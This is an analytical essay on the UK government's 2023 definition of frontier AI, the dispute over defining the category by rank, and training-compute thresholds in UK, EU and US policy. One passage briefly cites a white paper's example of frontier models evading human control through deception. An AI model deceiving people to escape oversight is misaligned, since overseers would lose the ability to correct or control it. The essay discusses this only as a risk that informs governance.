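# The UK's 2023 definition of frontier AI and the dispute over a category that moves

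## What the UK government defined in 2023, and for what purpose

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. The British government took up the term in 2023, when it was preparing to host the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and had to decide which AI the meeting would cover. *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper for the summit, defines the term as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

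A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks, from translating a letter to writing a computer program. In 2023 nearly all such models were foundation models, which developers train on broad data at scale and can then adapt to many tasks. The leading examples were large language models, which learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further on smaller, chosen datasets to shape their behaviour. The government named the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, and added that frontier AI need not be based on language models, then or later. It contrasted all of these with narrow AI, which is designed for one task or a small set of tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is narrow in this sense, and so are AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E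 3.

The last clause of the definition determines which models count as frontier AI. The definition gives no measure for "highly capable", and many models that nobody would call advanced can do a wide variety of tasks. Deciding whether a model is frontier AI therefore requires comparing it with the best existing models. The definition contains no test score or amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) that would settle the question alone. The paper's glossary has a shorter entry that omits "highly capable" and "general-purpose", but this makes almost no difference, because a model that can do many tasks and equals the best is already general and capable.

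Not everyone in government read the definition that way. In *Future risks of frontier AI*, an annex to the paper, the Government Office for Science adopted "the government's chosen definition" but said that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy, among other things, to "fully meet" it. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the definition's benchmark was the most advanced models of October 2023, and those models already met it. Perhaps the office thought no existing system was general enough to count as "general-purpose". The mistake is easy to make because "frontier AI" sounds like a level of ability.

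The government defined frontier AI to set an agenda. Its press notice, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, came out a week before the Bletchley Park summit and presented the paper as material for discussion there. The paper includes a statement that it "does not represent a policy position" of the government. A loose boundary did little harm for this purpose, because nobody at the summit had to decide whether a particular model counted as frontier AI, and no company's legal duties depended on the answer.

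### Where the wording came from

The definition appeared a month before the discussion paper. A footnote in the paper cites the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event first published on 25 September. The government revised that page several times before the summit, but the changes it listed concern attendees, events and a date. The website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI has an early copy, headed *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, which lists October's workshops as upcoming and already contains the definition word for word.

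In the introduction, the UK government wrote that its understanding of the term "builds on a number of existing definitions" used by civil society and companies, but it did not name those definitions. It also wrote that work was under way to identify where the frontier of AI development was and where it might move. The government had therefore defined the term before listing what it covered, and it expected that list to change.

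Two definitions from July 2023 are the obvious candidates. One is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do.

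The UK's definition does not mention danger, and this changes which models qualify. In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. On their definition, frontier AI may have had no members in the summer of 2023, whereas the UK's category can never be empty, because some models are always the most advanced. Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art as one way to find those that might be dangerous, and the UK turned that method into the definition. The government also wrote "general-purpose AI models" where the white paper has "foundation models", which leaves room for models built with some future technique.

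Toner and Fist separated these two senses in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, after workshops that their research centres in Washington held that summer. "Frontier AI" can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, or any model above a certain threshold of riskiness. The UK definition plainly uses the first sense, while Toner and Fist put the white paper under the second.

Some of the researchers who wrote the white paper later combined the two senses of the term. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they recalled having introduced it for models that are at the frontier in their capabilities and could be dangerous. The government was also not the first to define frontier AI by comparison with existing models. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues quoted another publication's definition, under which a model must be close to or above the average capabilities of the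 most capable existing models and must also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.

The other candidate is closer in its words. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they reserved the name "frontier model" for large machine-learning systems that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "exceed" those found in "the most advanced existing models". The companies used this as a membership test: an organisation had to develop and deploy such models to join. (The Forum has since replaced it with a rule based on a twelve-month interval.)

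The government kept the variety of tasks and the comparison with the most advanced models almost verbatim. It replaced "large-scale" and "machine-learning" with "highly capable general-purpose AI", so the definition does not depend on size or technique. Its most useful change was to write "match or exceed" instead of the companies' "exceed". Read strictly, the Forum's version covers a model only until its release, because the model then becomes one of the most advanced existing models and cannot exceed its own capabilities. The government's version covers the leading models for as long as they lead, along with any rival model that matches them.

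The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traced much of the summit's focus to the white paper. That seems fair for the summit's subject, severe risk from very capable models, but the definition's wording is closer to the Forum's announcement.

### What the summit covered and what it left out

A diagram in the discussion paper sorts AI into four groups. The summit's scope included frontier AI, such as cutting-edge language models, and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excluded low-risk narrow systems and what the government called "sub-frontier foundation models".

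The diagram uses different criteria for narrow systems and general-purpose models. Narrow systems are in scope if they are dangerous, while general-purpose models are judged by how they rank against each other. A foundation model behind the leaders is therefore out of scope regardless of what it can do. Unlike the label for excluded narrow systems, the label for these models does not include the words "low risk".

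The government explained this scope in the September introduction. It understood the most potentially dangerous AI capabilities to lie at the frontier of general-purpose models and, in some cases, in specific narrow systems. It included the narrow systems because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest AI of the future would be. A model's rank is a serviceable proxy for danger if the most dangerous capabilities are in the most advanced models. That assumption was reasonable in autumn 2023, because a new capability was likely to appear first in the models that cost the most to build. The best of these cost tens of millions of pounds and came from a handful of companies. But the assumption is about where danger lies at one time. It is not part of the definition, and the diagram works only while it holds.

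The government was mainly concerned about misuse, such as someone seeking help with a biological or cyber attack, and about loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and the automation of jobs to other international bodies and national policy. The discussion paper was even narrower in scope than the summit, because it excluded powerful narrow systems altogether.

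### The wording after October 2023

At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union adopted a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It repeats the UK's definition with three changes. It adds "including foundation models", replaces "can perform" with "could perform", and counts as frontier AI "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The UK's diagram had shown dangerous narrow AI as a separate group beside frontier AI. By including it, the declaration makes the term depend partly on how a system's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models and partly on the harm it could cause. The definition supports little more than the UK government's description of it in the chair's statement, "an initial mutual understanding of frontier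 AI".

Three months later, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a reply to a public consultation, made the case for eventually placing binding duties on the small number of companies that build the most powerful models. It noted that the government had used the term "frontier AI" for the summit, but it based its proposals on "highly capable general-purpose AI". The new term kept the old definition, under which models must match or exceed today's most advanced ones, except that "foundation models" replaced "AI models". The document also gave highly capable narrow AI a parallel definition with the same comparison.

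To identify the models a regulator would cover, however, the government proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could respond quickly to advances, rather than relying on the comparison. It suggested basing the first thresholds on capability forecasts from two proxies, the amount of compute used to train a model and capability benchmarking, by which it meant assessing a model's abilities in particular areas of risk. It thought that together these could predict capabilities reasonably well "at least for the time being". Its open questions included what a compound threshold would look like, and whether compute is a useful proxy at all if the thresholds keep moving.

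This retreat was sensible because a company planning to train a model cannot easily know how it will compare with those its competitors are about to release. The company can, however, estimate the compute it will use and test the model after training.

The original term came back in May 2024, at the second summit in the series, when leading AI companies agreed to publish and follow frameworks for managing severe risks. The text, as ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it, replaces "models" with "models or systems", and "today's most advanced models" with "the most advanced models". The first change extends the definition to the software and tools around a model. The second removes an ambiguity. On a strict reading, "today's" could have meant October 2023, which would have turned the definition into a fixed level that every later leading model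 would clear. Without that word, the comparison is with whatever is most advanced when someone applies the definition. Further companies signed up as late as February 2025, well over a year after the government wrote the original definition, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Its legal standing in late 2026

None of this gave the definition legal force. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee identified ten gaps, the first being the absence of definitions of acceptable harm and of thresholds for risk. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator. It has no statutory power to demand access,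 so it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

There was also no government AI bill in which the wording might have appeared. Two months earlier, a committee of MPs and peers had called on ministers to introduce one, with a scope that drew little on the 2023 definition. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposed a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and risk-based rules for others. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that the law should deal with "the entire AI supply chain and its lifecycle". The committee made 20 recommendations, which Rijo (2026) summarised in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* as including due diligence duties for developers and for the organisations that deploy their systems,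 and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

Such a bill would apply to many systems that the summit's organisers had placed out of scope. The committee's examples of harm include software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action or scans faces in public places. None of this software needs a model near the frontier, and the model's rank against its competitors makes no difference to the people affected.

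On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* also set out a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham had indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

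## A category defined by comparison: the moving-target argument and the replies

The 2023 definition can be read in two ways because it includes the word "today's", which the Seoul text left out. If "today" means October 2023, the threshold stays fixed at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the threshold rises whenever a developer builds a better model.

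In October 2023 GPT-4 was frontier AI whether "today's" is read as fixed or moving, since it was one of the most advanced models. If "today's" means October 2023, GPT-4 will always be frontier AI. If it means the time when the definition is applied, GPT-4 dropped out, most likely during 2024. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on charts that Anthropic published in December 2026, lists scores of 127 for GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4; 142.5 for OpenAI's o1, which came out in full at the end of 2024; and 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. On the moving reading, GPT-4 left the category because newer models surpassed it, without any change to GPT-4 itself.

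The October 2023 reading has the opposite problem of including too many models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, gives a timeline of the main open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Its ten entries run from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (Jernite, 2026), a talk by the head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models for about $6 million. Those American models were already well ahead of GPT-4, so all ten entries probably meet a standard set in October 2023. On this reading, the category includes nearly every serious model of the past two years and does little to distinguish among them.

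The government almost certainly meant the frontier to move as AI advances. It planned to track where the frontier might move, which would make no sense if the frontier were fixed. In the glossary to its September introduction, it also placed frontier AI "at the cutting edge of technological advancement", a description no one would apply to a model at GPT-4's level in 2026.

### Hard cases for "match or exceed"

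Even with the date settled, it can be unclear whether one model matches another. The government's own example is awkward because it counted the models behind ChatGPT as frontier AI, and in October 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 for paying customers and on the older GPT-3.5 for everyone else. Yet in the same paper, the government illustrated how fast the field was moving by noting that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. The research group Epoch AI has scored slightly later versions of both on its index, at about 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 126 for GPT-4 Turbo, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

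The product's name in the passage was probably shorthand for GPT-4. Read literally, though, the example means that a model can trail the leader by a wide margin and still "match" it. The category then becomes much larger than people supposed in 2023. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released for anyone to download that December, scored 118 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo.

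Models also lead on different tasks, and the government did not specify whether a model has to match the leaders on all of them, most of them or just one. If it must match them on every task, the category might be empty whenever no single model leads on everything. If one task is enough, some very small models qualify. Jernite gave the example of VibeThinker, a model from the Chinese company Weibo that is small enough to run on a personal device and reaches the level of Claude 4 in mathematics and coding. Comparing models overall is the sensible option, but someone then has to decide how much each task counts.

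Overall measures can disagree as well. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, at 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better). Anthropic's index puts o3 ahead, at 149 against 137. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such gaps arise because pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Which of the two models was more "advanced" in early 2025 therefore depends on whether one means the model after pretraining or the finished product.

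The definition refers to the "most advanced models" but doesn't say how many models that includes. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models when it was published. If a new model has to match only the weakest of the seven, that model sets the threshold. If only the top three counted, the threshold would be higher. Two careful people could therefore apply the definition on the same day and draw different lines.

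Models that companies have built but not released are the hardest case. The charts in Kaplan's post of 4 December 2026 include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported their scores as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, so two of them beat Fable 5.2, one by almost seven points. Anthropic already uses the November model inside the company.

If "today's most advanced models" includes those that run only in a company's own data centres, Fable 5.2 may not be frontier AI, and possibly no model on sale anywhere is. Anthropic could not be sure even about its November model, because OpenAI had an unreleased model of its own that month and Anthropic has no index score for it. A smaller developer could only guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".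 Outside assessors can provide only some of the missing information. After a visit with unusually deep access, the evaluation group METR reported its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might have helped other developers.

One solution is to use only released models as the standard of comparison. An unreleased model that does better "exceeds" them, so it still counts as frontier AI. Fable 5.2 stays in the category, and any developer can pay for access to the models it needs for comparison. The standard would lag behind the state of the art by however long companies hold their models back, but a slightly low standard is less of a problem than one nobody can identify. The government's wording does not require this interpretation,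 though adding one word would have done so.

### The argument against ranking

Better drafting could settle most of these cases. The moving-target argument would survive it, because its target is the use of rank at all. It goes as follows:

1. The harm a model can do depends on what it can do.
2. Whether a model is frontier AI depends on how it ranks against other models.
3. A model's rank can change while its abilities stay the same.

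Therefore, frontier status cannot by itself show which models need safeguards.

Suppose that models become dangerous at a particular level of ability. Until the best models reach that level, the definition covers only models that are not dangerous. Once they pass it, the definition covers the right models for a time. But as the leaders pull further ahead, a growing number of models are dangerous and no longer count as frontier AI. Missing these models is a worse error than the earlier excess of caution, because more people can usually get and afford models that have fallen behind the leaders.

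The premises have different advocates. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, relies on the link between harm and ability. It wants frontier AI laws to stay focused on models whose capabilities create exceptional risks, and it criticises definitions "unmoored from technical realities". Anderljung and colleagues relied on the same link when they defined frontier models by the danger they could pose. Third Way supplies the premises about rank. Its memo says that developers constantly train more advanced models, so the set of frontier models is "constantly changing", as are the capabilities that set them apart. The memo presents this as a fact about the term, without objecting to it. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a vocabulary guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to the argument's conclusion. It finds "frontier AI" suitable for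 the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against limiting governance to them.

People can improve a model long after its developer has finished training it, so the premise that its abilities stay the same needs correcting. In 2023 the UK government described several ways to improve a trained model, such as better prompts, access to tools like web browsers, a little further training on good data, and "scaffolds", which are programs that have a model draw up a plan and carry it out step by step. None of these needs much computing power, so a wide range of people could use them on any model they can get hold of. The correction makes the argument stronger, because it means an old model can fall in rank even while it becomes more capable.

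### What the replies establish

Defenders of the definition can accept the conclusion that rank is not enough "by itself" and still think rank is a useful guide. One reason is that the newest abilities are the least understood. The UK government admitted that nobody could reliably predict which specific capabilities a model would gain from more compute and data, and that users often found abilities after release that the developer's tests had missed. A testing team with a month and twenty models to choose from should therefore begin with the most advanced.

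This advice on what to test first is hard to fault, but it doesn't cover what to do after the test. Suppose the team finds that the leading model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and six months later two rivals overtake it. The model is now outside the category, even though people know more about its dangers than ever.

A bolder reply disputes the premise that harm depends only on what a model can do. Harm also depends on what everyone else can do, and society may adapt to older abilities. An attacker who uses a 2024 model to look for software flaws will find fewer if defenders have already searched the same code with a 2026 model. In such cases, a model's rank does help indicate how much harm it can do, because an older model becomes less dangerous as newer ones spread.

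The strength of the reply that society adapts to older models depends on the kind of harm. It works best where defenders can use new models as easily as attackers can and can quickly fix the weaknesses they find. It works badly for biological weapons, because a better chatbot does not make people immune to a disease that an older one helped to design. The reply also does not address the possibility that a model leaves the category before society has adapted to it. Competitors may overtake a model within weeks, while hospitals, software suppliers and governments may take longer to adapt or never do so. If adaptation is the reason to stop worrying about a model, the model should stay in the category until there is evidence of adaptation.

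Some defenders would say that all this asks too much of a definition that the government wrote for a meeting. That is fair as far as the meeting goes, since the government planned two days of discussion among about 100 participants, and no company's legal duties depended on the definition. But *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of terms in the field, says that definitions and metaphors can shape policy agendas as well as the enforceability of legal rules. The 2023 wording also remained in use after the meeting. Read literally, the promises that companies made in Seoul stop covering a model when better ones appear, and it is hard to believe that any signatory intended this.

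The last reply is that a fixed level would have become outdated. If the government had written GPT-4's level into its definition, dozens of models that no one regards as remarkable would have met it by 2026. This counts against that particular level, but less against fixed levels in general, because a line is not wrong just because more models cross it. If models at GPT-4's level were dangerous, ten downloadable successors would be more reason for concern, and if they were harmless, the line was too low from the start. The reply does show that someone has to revisit a fixed level as knowledge of the risks improves, but not that they should revise it whenever competing products are released.

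### Objections to the word and to its focus

Other critics object to the term regardless of which systems it covers. Gina Helfrich's "The harms of terminology", in *AI and Ethics*, criticises both the image of a frontier and the way the term draws attention away from present harms. Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) also criticises the image. It describes a frontier as an expanse waiting for someone to exploit it, and argues that the owners of large technology companies have used this picture to declare themselves accountable to no one.

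The "frontier" metaphor may well flatter the companies, but a new label would answer that objection. The government switched to "highly capable general-purpose AI" in 2024, but it still defined the category by comparison, so the category kept moving.

The complaint about focus has more substance. When the government published the agenda for the summit's first day, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the event, replied that ministers had let industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The blog post *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023) quotes the exchange. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023) called the summit a wrong turn that increasingly resembled "safety washing". At the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked,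 "is that not existential for her?" Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the remark in arguing against narrow ideas of safety.

The phrase "mostly imaginary" has become less convincing. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as 机器之心 reported. A company can misjudge the risks of its own product, but it is unlikely to postpone one over a danger it thinks is imaginary. Harris's point is unaffected, since it rests on a harm that was already happening and doesn't require a frontier model.

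The government explained why it left such harms to others. In the September introduction, it said it did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks" of AI. It wanted the summit to complement existing work without duplicating it, and named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process, along with its own white paper on AI regulation. It also said these risks come from AI "both at the frontier and not". That is perhaps the best argument for its choice, because a category based on rank does not help identify harms that occur at every rank.

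The Center for Data Innovation defends a similar division in law. Rules on discrimination and surveillance, such as those in Colorado and Illinois, govern how people use a system, while frontier AI laws govern how developers build one. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025) answers the charge of distraction more directly, defending thinking ahead about frontier systems as long as it keeps to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. Neither defence helps if the harms outside the frontier category go unaddressed. Three years after Bletchley, a committee of MPs and peers was still asking British ministers for a law to cover the harms that the summit had left to others.

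Jernite's criticism is more technical. If it is right, the definition has a more basic problem than the moving-target argument suggests, because abilities do not form a single scale on which a model could lose its rank. In the talk, Jernite asked who benefits from the idea of a single frontier and listed several others, including training efficiency, speed, small size, transparency and specialised fields such as biology. One slide, headed "no unified 'capabilities'", uses published results for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do with models. Jernite cited research by Nagle and Yue to argue that customers spend more than $25 billion on proprietary models where open ones have equal benchmark scores, probably in part because the proprietary models handle a wider range of uses.

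The Epoch Capabilities Index is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Epoch AI gives each model one number and fits a curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from that number. If abilities were unrelated, that number would predict very little. The gap of more than 50 points between GPT-4o and Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's version of the index is certainly not an accident of which tests were included. But the definition applies at the top of the scale, where the differences are small. On Anthropic's version, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A different choice of benchmarks or settings could plausibly reverse that order.

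## Fixing the line by training compute

Lawmakers who wanted a fixed definition of frontier AI have mostly written it as an amount of training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They chose this measure because a developer can calculate it without choosing benchmarks or knowing what its competitors have built, and it does not change when someone else releases a better model.

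For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, from which it learns. For every token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

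6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek's V3, the base of its R1 model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate about 18 times as high.

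Outsiders who don't know these numbers can estimate training compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Real training runs take longer because chips never run at full speed throughout.

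It is less clear which training to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They found that later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Many companies might also adjust the same model, and if later training counted, each would have to measure the compute again. A recital in the EU's AI Act instead counts the compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data.

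### Where lawmakers drew the line

The first American threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued in the same week as the Bletchley summit. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the order set a much lower line, 10²³. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month later, so the general threshold lapsed before any known model had crossed it at release. (The order also covered training that companies were only planning.)

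The EU chose a line ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. The developer can contest the presumption. Otherwise it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute of the EU's line, but well short of the American one. DeepSeek's V3 is below both, although the R1 model built on it performed nearly as well as the leading American models.

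California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set the line at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would override all three laws where they govern frontier AI, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026.

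### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute on largely practical grounds. Training compute takes little effort to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when it cannot yet test the model or count its users. Companies that rent out chips could confirm the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also excludes small firms.

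Compute also has some connection with ability. Models predict text better as training compute increases, following regular patterns known as scaling laws, and better prediction tends to go with greater ability. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will therefore usually end up with a weaker model, which makes the threshold hard to evade.

Heim and Koessler called training compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and a cruder one for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter. A model above the threshold would come to the regulator's attention, and its developer would have to test it. The safeguards required would depend on the results.

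Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who had been one of the outside experts reviewing the UK's discussion paper, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds of the kind governments had adopted would probably fail. Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. A smaller model doesn't always take less compute to train, because it can learn from far more text, but this one did. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10²³ for the Llama model, less than a fifth as much.

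Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for and had misdescribed the laws that use them. Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold, because testing will clear them, at some cost to the developer. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because these are never sent for testing. If regulators rely on testing to learn which models are dangerous, they have to set the threshold low enough to err on the side of testing too many.

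### How a fixed number goes out of date

As training runs grow, more models cross any fixed line. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The paper estimates the size of the largest future training runs from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, which together imply growth of 4.6 times a year. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest in roughly the historical pattern.

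The projections for 2027 range from about 10 models, if investment stalls, to about 80, if it booms. For 2030, they range from 61 to 528. Epoch AI counted a base model and its later versions as one, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more. On any of these projections, a regulator that began with a handful of models would soon have dozens or hundreds to supervise unless lawmakers raised the threshold.

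Better training methods are a reason to lower it instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on one numerical scale without assuming that ability rises with compute. This lets researchers compare how much compute different models needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. If a certain ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then

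- after one year it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- after two years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ therefore makes up for little more than a year of progress. California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP 23 months after the executive order had used the same number. At the same rate of improvement, a run of that size could by then produce a model that would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods, so California was regulating a much more capable class of model than the order had.

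The sixfold rate is an average, so it may not hold for every developer or ability. Heim and Koessler expected the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk to weaken gradually. But two years is a short time in legislation, and even at half the average rate, the compute requirement would fall ninefold in that time.

Distillation can further reduce the training compute needed. A developer has a strong model produce examples and trains a smaller model on them, and the smaller model's total does not normally include the compute used to train the strong one. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with several existing small models, using about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Distillation can also happen without the original developer's consent, and Anthropic has asked for official channels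 through which companies could report such cases.

Reinforcement learning complicates any threshold that counts only pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives figures from Kaplan's article for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their pretraining loss was almost identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, so most of the gains must have come after pretraining. Heim and Koessler already knew that work done after pretraining could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would, and their advice to leave it out of the count looks worse in hindsight.

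Even a training-compute threshold that includes every stage of training leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can solve problems it would fail in a single quick attempt if a user lets it reason for an hour or runs a hundred copies that check one another's work, but its training compute stays the same.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the dispute over 10²⁵

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading companies used, because the companies kept the figures secret from competitors. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people generally overestimated the compute behind its models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心.

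*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic had clarified that its total includes training after the first stage, so the low total is not due to omitting reinforcement learning. A law that relied on a 10²⁶ threshold could therefore count every stage, as California's does, and still not cover some of the year's most capable models. McCandlish said that this had already happened, with a rule based only on that threshold leaving an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

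The disclosure also weakens Epoch AI's projection somewhat. Epoch AI had to estimate the compute of many models from outside, and it assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing quickly. If other companies have become as efficient as Anthropic, fewer models than it projected may be above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. That would reduce the workload of a regulator with a small staff, but only because the efficient models would fall below the threshold.

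Anthropic had proposed a lower line before it published these figures. It supported SB 53 but called 10²⁶ a starting point. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommended that federal law apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. McCandlish acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models probably fall between the two lines.

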